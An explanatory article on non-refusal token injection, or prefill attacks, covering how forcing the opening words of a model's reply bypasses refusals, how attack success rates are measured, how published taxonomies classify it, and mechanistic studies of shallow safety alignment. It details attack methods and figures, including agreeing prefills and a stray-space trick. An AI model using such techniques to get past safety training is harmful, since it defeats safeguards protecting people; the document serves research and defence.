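# Non-refusal token injection: how it differs from prompt-based jailbreaks and how its success is measured

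## How a model refuses, and what it means to write its first words

Non-refusal token injection is a kind of jailbreak, an attempt to make a language model behave in ways its safety training aims to prevent, such as answering a request it was trained to decline. Someone other than the model writes the opening words of its response as though it had already agreed to help, and the model continues from there. The technique does not change the model's parameters, and it can work without changing the wording of the request. Researchers usually report its effect as an attack success rate, a percentage that depends heavily on how they set up the test.

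### Tokens, turns and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back in to get the next token. Each calculation uses all the preceding text, including the model's own output, and is the same whether the model produced the earlier tokens or somebody typed them.

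A chat model adds a layout to this process. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers who use the company's Claude models, explains that developers train the model on conversations in which a user and an assistant take alternate turns. Special marker tokens show where a turn begins, whose turn it is and where the response ends. When someone types into an ordinary chat window, the software wraps the text in the markers for a user turn, opens an empty assistant turn after it, and lets the model fill that turn until it produces the end marker, according to *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026). The user doesn't control the layout and cannot write in the assistant's turn.

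Models learn to refuse late in training. A model first picks up a good deal of harmful information from its initial training text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, describe the standard method as fine-tuning on pairs of harmful questions and refusals. Developers also use ratings from people or other models to reward preferred responses. After this training, when a user makes a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal ("I can't", "I'm sorry") have a high probability at the start of the assistant's turn, and the tokens that begin an answer have a low one. But fine-tuning does not explicitly remove the harmful information, as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis point out, so the model may still be able to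 produce the answer.

### The generation formula with and without a prefill

Let x stand for everything the model receives before it responds, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the response. In normal use the model supplies the probabilities for every one of them, beginning with the first:

y₁ ~ P(· | x)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the bar means "given". The second token comes from P(· | x, y₁), the third from P(· | x, y₁, y₂), and so on.

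The first tokens of a response are its response prefix. A prefill is a response prefix that someone other than the model has written. If the prefill is k tokens long, and ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ are those tokens, then no draw takes place for the first k positions. Generation starts at the next one:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) sets out the attack in this form. P is the same function with the same parameters in both lines, and only the terms to the right of the bar differ.

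The chance that a model produces a given response is the product of the chances at each step. For a harmful answer that begins with an agreeing phrase, the model must produce the phrase and then carry on helpfully. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety training has reduced the chance of the agreeing phrase to 1 in 1,000, and that once the phrase is there the model goes on to help 6 times in 10. Without a prefill, the model reaches a harmful answer by this route 6 times in 10,000. With the phrase supplied as a prefill, it does so 6 times in 10, because the prefill removes the factor that safety training had reduced most and leaves the other unchanged.

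That second factor is also why the attack can fail, since a model may still refuse after an opening that agrees. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, sometimes refused directly after the opening they had forced on it. They attributed this to a content filter around the model, though the formula allows for it without one.

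An older guide for programmers, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, gives a harmless example. The user asks the model for its favourite colour, and a model might well decline by saying it has no favourites. The writer of the prefill includes that disclaimer but then chooses an answer for the model: "if I had to pick, it would be green because". The model's own first token comes after "because". It could still back out, but only by breaking off mid-sentence, and the most likely continuation is a reason for liking green.

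The operation becomes an attack when a harmful request takes the place of the harmless question. *Non-refusal token injection*, or token injection for short, is a jailbreak that uses a prefill to replace the refusal the model would otherwise begin. *INSEP* (2026), a study of defences, describes it as an attack that "writes the opening of the model's own reply".

In models that reason before giving a final answer, "first tokens" can mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the final answer. An attacker can place the prefill at either position, and Struppek and colleagues tested both. A report of an attack on such a model should therefore specify which position the attack used.

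### Prefill as an ordinary programming tool

Programmers used prefills for ordinary, legitimate reasons, and many still do. The most common is to control the format of a response. If a program needs its answer in JSON, a notation for structured data, a prefill of one opening brace makes the model start on the data without an introduction. Anthropic's reference page gives a multiple-choice example in which the prefill ends in an open bracket, so the natural next token is the letter of an option. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to force a response to begin as Python code. The documentation for Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggests prefills for giving a customer-service greeting that must never vary, resuming a response that ran into a length limit, and keeping a fictional character in voice. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Prefill-Based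 Jailbreak* that prefilling can make a model follow a required structure more consistently than instructions in the prompt.

One ordinary use of prefills is very close to the attack. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says customers once used them to steer around unnecessary refusals. A programmer who does this for an innocent question about medication performs the same operation as an attacker. Only the request differs, so a test of token injection has to start with requests that the model should refuse.

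Access to prefilling has narrowed. Anthropic withdrew prefills of the final assistant turn starting with its Claude 4.6 models, saying that better instruction-following had made most uses unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request with a prefill still returns an error on the company's models of November 2026. When Li and colleagues chose their test models in 2025, OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not support prefills either. Moonshot does offer the feature on Kimi K3.1 Pro, under the name Partial Mode. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can prefill its responses because they control every token that goes into it.

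When a hosted service accepts a prefill, it may return only the text the model wrote. Kimi's documentation tells programmers to join the prefill and the model's text themselves. The joined text reads as one response, so anyone who assesses it for harm needs to know where the prefill ends.

Engineers also use "prefilling" in an unrelated sense, for the step in which a language model processes the whole prompt before producing its first token. The model stores the intermediate results in a key-value cache so that later steps don't repeat the work. This happens with every prompt, harmless or not, and serves only to save computation. Li and colleagues distinguish the two senses at the start of their paper. Literature searches for "prefill" will turn up the engineering sense more often.

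### Names and history

Token injection goes by several names, of which "prefill attack" is now the most common. Xue and colleagues write "prefilling jailbreak attack", and Wang and colleagues write "output prefix jailbreak". *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "priming attack".

Some similar names refer to other methods. "Priming attack" is ambiguous because *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses* (2025) uses it for a method that builds up harmful context over several rounds of conversation. "Prefix injection" is older than the other names and refers to an instruction in the prompt. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis use "sockpuppetting" only for a hybrid in which an optimisation program tunes the text inside the assistant's turn.

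The history starts with prefix injection, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) described in July 2023. *Jailbroken* defined a jailbreak as submitting a modified prompt in place of the original, without altering the message history. Its prefix injection prompts asked the model to begin its response with a harmless-looking phrase, chosen so that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. The wording mattered, because GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers when the phrase was replaced with a bare greeting. In present terms, this is a prompt-based jailbreak because it changes only the text the model receives. The model still writes its whole response, including the opening phrase, and can decline to write that phrase.

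Other researchers in 2023 used computation to get the same opening, searching for strings of characters that would make the model begin by agreeing when attached to a prompt. Vega and colleagues put the time for such a search at one to two hours per request. The search is unnecessary for a model running on the attacker's own machine, because the attacker can write the agreeing phrase directly into the assistant's turn. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (October 2023) combined affirmative prefixes with a second technique. In December, Vega and colleagues followed with an attack that relied on the prefill alone, using a helper model to write each opening in about a second. Struppek and colleagues credit Vega and colleagues with the first demonstration on open-weight models, though the October study arguably shares that credit.

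The attack continued to draw attention because it outlasted defences against other jailbreaks. Xue and colleagues wrote that by the end of 2024, some newly released models, including Llama 3.1, could reject every attempt by well-known prompt-based attacks and still be jailbroken by a prefill. Larger studies followed. Wang and colleagues compared the effect of the same text in the prompt and at the start of the response. Li and colleagues tested the attack on six commercially available models whose interfaces accepted prefills, and called their study the first systematic one to their knowledge. That description fits hosted models better than open ones. Struppek and colleagues then tested 23 types of prefill in a study that covered 50 models from six providers.

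By July 2026, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* could treat the attack as public knowledge and study only its mechanism, on small open-weight models. Work on countermeasures continues. *INSEP* appeared in November 2026, as did *J-Anchor*, a method that restores a model's internal refusal signals while it generates text.

### The attack success rate

Nearly all of these studies report an attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form it is a fraction:

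ASR = number of requests for which the attack succeeded ÷ number of requests tried

The denominator counts base requests, which are harmful requests as they appear in a dataset, before anyone applies an attack. Vega and colleagues, for example, tried 485 of them on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The ASR was zero without their attack and 66.19% with it, which works out to 321 successes.

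Any measure of an attack's success depends on the requests chosen, the number of attempts each request gets, and the judge, which is the rule, classifier, language model or person that decides what counts as a success. Changing any one of these can change the result a lot, even when the model and the type of attack stay the same.

Xue and colleagues applied six-token prefills to several models and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Which dataset was harder to attack depended on the model. Switching from the AdvBench dataset to SorryBench raised the success rate for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 29.8% to 38.9%, but lowered it for Vicuna, an open model of similar size, from 92.1% to 76.4%.

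Extra attempts can only help the attacker. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three wordings of the prefill on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. This raised the attack success rate by up to 38 percentage points over the standard wording alone.

The 66.19% that Vega and colleagues reported came from Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful text. When one of them labelled responses to the same attack by hand, the figure was 90.89%.

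## Telling token injection from prompt-based jailbreaks

A successful token injection and a successful prompt-based jailbreak can produce exactly the same text, in which the model agrees to help and then does. Such a response isn't enough to identify the attack, but a log of the model's input or a careful methods section usually is.

### Three questions

Token injection differs from a prompt-based jailbreak mainly in who wrote the first response tokens, which come right after the marker that opens the assistant's final turn. If the model generated the first token after that marker, the attack isn't token injection, even if the token signals compliance. If a person or a program placed it there, the token is part of a prefill.

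The distinction also depends on whether the attack changes the user's request. Comparing everything the model received before its response with the base request in its usual layout shows whether it did. A suffix, a persona, a translation and an invented earlier conversation all count as changes, even if the original request still appears word for word. An attack that changes the request and adds a prefill is a hybrid.

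Attacks also differ in the access they need. Some need only a chat window, while others need a programming interface, control over the layout around the user's text, or access to the model's parameters. The access needed rarely decides the class of an attack, but it determines who can carry it out and against which models.

The generation formula distinguishes the families in the same way. A prompt-based jailbreak replaces x with an altered input x′, and the model draws its first token from P(· | x′). Token injection keeps x and starts generation from P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ). Editing the weights (the model's parameters) replaces P. Changing the sampling settings keeps P and x but changes how the software picks each token, for example by letting it pick unlikely tokens more often.

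| Family | Who writes the first response tokens? | Is the request unchanged? | Access needed | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and persuasion | The model | No | A chat window | x |
| Encoding and translation | The model | No | A chat window | x |
| Optimised suffixes | The model | No | Gradients or many queries for the search; a chat window to use the result | x |
| Token injection | Someone else | Yes | Control of the start of the assistant's turn | The prefill ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ |
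| Changed sampling settings | The model | Yes | Control of the settings, sometimes token probabilities | The rule for picking tokens |
| Edited weights | The model | Yes | The ability to change the parameters | P |

Creating an optimised suffix takes more access to the model than using one. The search often relies on gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and only someone with the model's parameters can compute them. The finished suffix may work on other models, where the attacker only has to type it. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) place attacks on sampling between these two levels of access, because the attacker controls the settings or sees token probabilities but doesn't have the parameters.

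### Hard cases

Asking the model to begin by agreeing, as in the prefix injection of Wei and colleagues, is a prompt-based jailbreak because the model still writes the opening phrase itself. In a paper, "prefix" can mean the start of the prompt, a phrase the prompt asks for, or a real prefill, so the word alone doesn't identify the type of attack.

An optimised suffix can produce the same opening without an explicit request for it. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of GCG, a widely used search program, as a response that begins with an agreeing phrase. The program keeps changing the suffix until the model is likely to begin that way. The suffix might raise the chance of the agreeing phrase from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, whereas a prefill supplies the phrase so that the model doesn't have to generate it. The suffix attack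 is prompt-based because the model still writes its own opening.

Besides plain prefills, which need no search, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis explored a version of their attack that runs this kind of search on text inside the assistant's turn. This hybrid version produces a prefill, but finding it requires the computation and access that a suffix search does.

Input text can also pass for an assistant turn. Many programming interfaces let the caller send a conversation history, and an attacker can invent one in which the assistant has already complied with harmful requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, treat such invented histories as a way to strengthen other attacks. The attack is still prompt-based, because the invented turns are complete and the software opens a new assistant turn after them, all of which the model writes. The same words would be a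 prefill if they came last and the assistant's turn were still open.

Someone with only a chat window might type text that imitates the layout of an assistant turn. Software normally treats this text as part of the user's message and starts a new assistant turn after it, so the attack is again prompt-based. But badly built software might treat the imitation as a real assistant turn and let the model continue from inside it, as it would from a prefill. This is also a hybrid, because the attacker works only through the user's message but the model continues from an opening it didn't write.

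A stray token can come from the chat format. Through an error in another experiment, Lin and colleagues found that a single space after the label introducing the assistant's turn made several open models answer harmful requests. They tested 100 requests from AdvBench and counted a response as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. Adding the space raised the share of harmful responses from 3% to 100% for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and from 21% to 58% for a Mistral model of the same size. The share stayed at 0% for Llama 2 and rose from 0% to 3% for Llama 3.

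By the test above, the space is a one-token prefill because it comes after the assistant's label and the model didn't generate it. This holds even though a space expresses no agreement and Lin and colleagues describe it as a change to the model's input. The space also displaces the refusal. In training text, a space that is its own token usually comes before a number, and 82% of Vicuna's responses began with a number when the space was added, compared with none without it. The request stays the same, so this is token injection and not a hybrid. It also needs the access that token injection requires, since Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who could edit the chat layout but not the weights.

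The same experiments give a reason to classify attacks by the authorship of the text rather than its meaning. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interface accepted prefills, prefilling a single word of agreement gave a rate of 14%, compared with 19% for no prefill. Prefilling one character with no meaning of its own raised the rate to 58%. *INSEP* also tests a prefill that turns the request into a heading, so that the model continues a document that has already started.

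Lin and colleagues used the stray space to test how fragile refusals are, and did not propose it as a practical attack. But it is a practical problem for anyone measuring attacks, because a stray space in a test program's layout can turn an intended control run into a weak token injection.

In models that reason before they answer, a prefill is token injection whether it opens the reasoning or the final answer. If the prefill opens the reasoning, the model can still change course in the rest of the reasoning, and it writes the start of the final answer itself. If the prefill opens the final answer, the model may already have reasoned its way to a refusal. If an attacker instead pastes invented reasoning into the user's message, the attack is prompt-based because that text is part of the input.

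### Where published taxonomies put token injection

Struppek and colleagues distinguish attacks on the input, changes to the parameters, and prefills, which roughly matches the division made by the three questions. They observe that earlier research had concentrated on the first two. Other schemes organise attacks differently, and several have no category for prefills.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has one of these. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, define a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to get round safety constraints. They consider only what an outside user without special privileges can do with a single message, and sort attacks into four branches by how the message is manipulated:

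- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request and keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation, such as a code or a data format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or to adopt a persona that has none.
- Composition and ordering arranges harmless and harmful pieces so that the whole gets past the safeguards.

Maple and colleagues keep the scope narrow so that every attack prompt falls into exactly one category. They want separate laboratories to label each prompt alike and results to stay comparable between releases of the benchmark. They criticise schemes that sort attacks by the harm they cause, because these put very different techniques under one label. They also criticise schemes that sort by system component or stage of development, because these group prompts with poisoned training data and leave it unclear what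 a test has measured. Out of the same caution, they withheld comparative results until they know how reliably judges handle each type of attack.

Maple and colleagues exclude conversations over several turns, tampering with training, weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, instructions hidden in outside documents or tools, and the deception of people. Prefills aren't on this list, but they also fall outside the scheme because they aren't part of the message a user submits. The scheme mentions steering a model with prefixes, but these are prefixes of the prompt. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark built this way and still be vulnerable to token injection. Hybrids are harder to classify, since Maple and colleagues set aside even prompts that mix several techniques with no dominant one.

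FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, sorts attacks by the part of the input they alter. Timm and colleagues list five such layers: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the message history, the user's prompt, the tools, and follow-up messages. Each of their 67 techniques can act on one or more layers, which suits their aim of combining low-cost, publicly known methods and testing them in bulk on hosted models. The list omits the opening of the response, which is what a prefill sets, although Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, who wrote the large study of prefills, contributed to the report. Timm and colleagues describe the collection as a working set, not a complete one. They also exclude attacks that search repeatedly against a live target, which rules out GCG and many optimised suffixes. Their leaderboard is evidence about fixed prompt-based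 jailbreaks and shouldn't be read as a measure of exposure to prefills.

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence, divides attacks into those that manipulate the input and those that interfere with generation. It classes prefilling as "decoding manipulation" (decoding is picking tokens one after another) because prefilling exploits safety training that depends on the first few tokens of a refusal. A classifier that screened incoming text often mistook prefilled attacks for harmless requests, so Fang and colleagues added protection during generation.

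Their category is still loose because it groups token injection with changes to sampling settings. Those settings change the rule for picking tokens, whereas a prefill keeps the rule and changes the text that comes before the next pick. Their mathematical definition of a jailbreak is even looser. In it, the attacker chooses all the text before the harmful continuation, which could be either an altered prompt or a forced opening. This is a reasonable description of what the model computes, but it omits who wrote which part of the text, which is the only difference between token injection and prompt-based jailbreaks.

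Hong and colleagues first separate attacks through a public interface from attacks that need local control of the model. They then classify attacks by where the attacker intervenes and by how the attacker finds or generates the attack, for instance by a genetic search or with another language model. A separate taxonomy sorts the weaknesses that attacks exploit, such as a readiness to play roles or to follow any instruction. One attack can carry several labels, because many attacks use combinations that a single label would hide. This handles hybrids better than the one-category rule at MLCommons, but it makes the totals overlap.

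None of Hong and colleagues' subcategories is devoted to prefills. The one with the closest name, "prefix/suffix manipulation", covers optimised strings at the start or end of the prompt. Classifying attacks by access first also separates prefill attacks into two groups, because a prefill on a downloaded model needs local control, while the same prefill on a hosted model goes through a public interface. Hong and colleagues list Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's paper on adaptive attacks under heuristic search, but Fang and colleagues cite it as an example of prefilling, so a count of prefill studies based on the survey's categories would miss it.

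### Who can write the first tokens

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can always prefill its responses. People who use the same model through a company's app or service can do so only if the interface passes the prefill to the model, so the model's exposure to prefilling depends on how people access it.

Anthropic's documentation shows that the company once promoted prefilling as a distinctive strength of Claude but has since withdrawn it completely from its newer models. A version of the older guide that promoted prefilling already barred it when the model used extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a reasoning stage. The general withdrawal began with Claude 4.6 and now extends to the company's small, fast models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefills in code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. The notes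 also set 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates the change. Exposure therefore depends on the exact model version.

The newest Claude models also restrict related attacks. Anthropic tells programmers moving to Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out the sampling settings, some values of which produce an error. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, programmers must return the model's reasoning exactly as they received it, and the service ties each block of reasoning to the earlier conversation and to the model that produced it. Reasoning written by an attacker should therefore fail the service's check. The check does not stop people from inventing a conversation history without reasoning, because it applies only when a request sends reasoning back.

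DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, still document prefilling as a feature of their interfaces. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not support it in 2025.

Software between the tester and the model can turn a token injection attack into a prompt-based one without warning. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a feature that would do this in Agno, a framework for building AI agents. If a conversation ends with an assistant turn and the model doesn't accept prefills, Agno adds a user message to the end so that the request goes through, both on Anthropic's own service and on the cloud platforms that resell Claude. This is useful for ordinary programs, but in a test of token injection it turns the intended prefill into a finished earlier turn, and the model writes its whole response itself. The tester would then record a low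 success rate for token injection without having tested it.

Before a test begins, the tester can use a harmless request to check how a prefill reaches the model. The tester supplies a prefill that stops in the middle of a sentence. If the model completes the sentence, it probably received the prefill as the start of its response. If it begins a new sentence or comments on the unfinished one, it probably received the prefill as part of the conversation.

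## Why forced opening tokens weaken refusal

A model that normally refuses a harmful request will often answer it if someone else starts its response with a few words of agreement. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its response and has little effect on the rest. They call this shallow safety alignment, and later work builds on their explanation.

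### Safety training and the first few tokens

Chat models' refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Gemma, a Google model of similar size, began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues tested how much safety such openings could provide on their own. They used base models, which have had their initial training but no safety training, and prefilled the responses with refusals. Token injection also fixes the opening tokens, but its aim is to prevent refusal. GPT-4 judged that the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a prefill, 16.4% after "I cannot", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". With the same longer opening, the rate for Gemma's base model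 fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had learned only from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining rarely goes on to help.

Training can therefore make a model look safe by doing little more than raising the probability of a refusal opening. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training tends to change little beyond the opening. First, people who write example responses don't naturally write ones that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. Second, reward-based training scores responses the model generates, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so the training rarely penalises what would follow one.

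In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero without changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow it. The model would then appear safe in normal use but would still give the harmful answer if an attacker inserted that first token.

### Measuring the change at each position

To measure how deep the training goes, Qi and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with its base model one position at a time. They gave both models the same harmful request x and the same harmful answer h, which came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k, both models had read the answer up to the token before, and each assigned probabilities to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

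Dₖ = Σ P_safe(v) · ln( P_safe(v) ÷ P_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on x and h₁, …, hₖ₋₁. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token, and large when the safety-trained model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that only two tokens are possible at each position, one that refuses and one that complies.

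| Position | Base model: refuse / comply | Safety-trained model: refuse / comply | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% / 95% | 99% / 1% | 2.91 |
| 6, after five tokens of a harmful answer | 2% / 98% | 5% / 95% | 0.016 |

At position 1 the calculation is 0.99 · ln(0.99 ÷ 0.05) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 ÷ 0.95), or about 2.91. At position 6 it is 0.05 · ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) + 0.95 · ln(0.95 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.016. The training has changed the first position about 180 times as much as the sixth. The measured curves for Llama 2 and Gemma have the same general shape, with high divergence over the first few tokens and much lower divergence afterwards.

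Qi and colleagues point out that the measure does not distinguish a shift toward refusal from a shift toward compliance. If a base model is evenly split between the two, training it to refuse 90% of the time or to comply 90% of the time gives the same divergence of 0.37. A high divergence late in a response therefore does not prove safety, and the claim about depth also needs a behavioural test.

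For that test, Qi and colleagues prefilled the Llama 2 chat model with the first tokens of the harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from near zero with no prefill to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty, so most of the effect came from the first five tokens. Because the prefills came from real harmful answers, they supplied some content as well as an agreeable tone, and a bare phrase of agreement might have less effect. Depth appears to be the cause, since further training on responses that start harmfully and then turn to refusal cut the forty-token rate to 4.5%.

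"Shallow" is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Standard training on preferred and rejected responses gave a mean suppression of 3.3 over positions 20 to 100, averaged across three models. It therefore still had some effect that far into the response, but a much weaker one than a staged version of the training, which raised the mean to 9.0.

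The same weakness helps explain why optimised suffixes and changed sampling settings can work without a prefill, though Qi and colleagues don't claim it explains every jailbreak.

### The same words before and after the marker

If safety training acts mainly at the start of the response, text placed there should have more effect than the same text in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by placing a snippet either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the response, so the two inputs differed only in whether the snippet came before or after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In a third version, the prompt asked the model to begin its response with a set phrase.

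On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, putting the snippet at the end of the prompt succeeded for 2% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions, and 1% of those in AdvBench. Asking for the phrase succeeded for 4% and 3%. Putting the snippet at the start of the response succeeded for 69% and 58%, according to the chart that compares positions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same chart shows 53% and 38% with the snippet at the start of the response, and 0% and 1% with it in the prompt.

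The chart seems to overstate the effect of position. All four of its figures for the start of the response match the results that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere for a second, hybrid version of their attack, which also replaces the harmful request with a neutral instruction. With the original request left in place, the prefill succeeded 48% and 52% of the time on Llama 3, which is still a very large effect. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded only 2% of the time on each dataset, so position alone made almost no difference there.

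A larger comparison supports the result for open-weight models. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 such models from 13 families, using text that imitates the start of a model's reasoning. When placed at the end of the prompt, this text raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points for models that answered directly and by 2.8 points for models that reasoned first. When placed at the start of the response, it raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively.

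Some models could recover from the prefill if they reasoned before answering. Under the stronger version of the prefill, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests when it answered directly and to none when it reasoned first. Li, Zhen and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of position to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In every layer of Llama 3 except the first, the snippet received more attention when placed at the start of the response than at the end of the prompt. This suggests that attention plays a role, but attention weights only indicate where a model draws information from. Testing whether that attention causes the harmful answer requires blocking it and observing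 what the model does.

### Inside the model during a prefill

Alex Kwon ran that experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a hidden state, to tell harmful AdvBench requests from harmless instructions using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

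The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused every harmful request without a prefill, but only 3 in 100 with a short agreeing prefill. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe gave the requests it now answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless instructions, so the model still represented those requests as harmful. In three other small models, the scores for such requests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

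Part of this result follows from how language models work. A model computes the hidden state at each token from that token and the ones before it. A prefill comes after the prompt, so it cannot change any state in the prompt, and the harm score is the same with or without the attack. The experiment also found that the score was high to begin with, so the failure to refuse was not caused by a failure to detect the harm.

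The harm signal still has some influence on whether a model refuses, though a strong prefill appears to override it. Kwon found a weaker prefill under which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance.

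Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm signal to the response's hidden states during the attack.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First token only | 9% |
| First half of the response | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole response | 41% |

The "response" in this test consisted of only the prefill and 18 generated tokens, so its first half ended about seven tokens after the prefill. Restoring refusal also required adding the signal at the prefill positions, because adding it only to the generated tokens brought refusal back to 3% at most. This fits the shallow-alignment account but extends the vulnerable part beyond the first token.

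Some of the recovery came from disrupting the model's hidden state, not from the harm signal itself. In a related test, the harm signal restored refusal for 48% of requests, while random changes of the same size restored it for 14% on average. Replacing the entire hidden state at the start of the response with an average "harmful" state restored refusal completely, but so did replacing it with an average "harmless" one. The most convincing intervention used the difference between the model's hidden states when it refuses and when it is under attack. Adding that difference over the first half of the response restored refusal for 74% of requests that Kwon had not used to calculate it, while a random change of the same size restored none.

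In the attention experiment, blocking the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill raised refusal from 3% to 24%. Refusal was 1% when an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked, and 4% when only the later tokens were blocked from attending to the prefill. Attention to the prefill is therefore one cause of the harmful answer, as Wang and colleagues had supposed, but it accounts for only part of the effect.

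Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the same model, which has no safety training and so no trained refusal for a prefill to suppress. The same block still cut the share of responses with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%, with the control at 66%. Base and safety-trained models depend on the prefill in much the same way, which suggests that the cause is ordinary continuation, the tendency of any language model to continue text in the direction it has already taken.

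Safety training does have some effect. When the block made the compliant continuation less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal tokens in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. The base-model result shows that ordinary continuation is enough to make a model depend on the prefill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect specific to safety training.

The wording of the prefill also affected both whether the model refused and whether its answer was harmful. After a one-word agreement, adding the harm signal brought refusal back to 86%, but after a longer promise of a detailed answer, it brought refusal back to 12% at most. When the prompt contained a harmful request but the prefill was an agreement to write a poem, the model almost never refused and produced no harmful instructions.

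These results come mostly from small models. Kwon showed the basic effect on four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and ran the full set of internal experiments on two of them. The prefill was somewhat less effective on larger models, lowering refusal from 98% to 24% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3. On that Qwen model, blocking attention to the prefill did not restore refusal. Kwon also detected refusals by matching a list of phrases, so evasive replies could be counted as compliance. In a manual check of 48 responses from the smallest model that were not counted as refusals, 45 contained harmful content.

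### First tokens that a reasoning model writes itself

In some reasoning models, the tendency to refuse weakens at the first token of the response, even when nobody prefills it. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring the strength of a refusal signal at each token on harmful requests. The signal was broadly similar in both groups while the models processed the prompt. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models.

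The models wrote those tokens themselves, so this was not token injection. Most of their responses began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. An agreeable first word in a reasoning model's log is therefore weak evidence that the model was attacked or that it went on to help.

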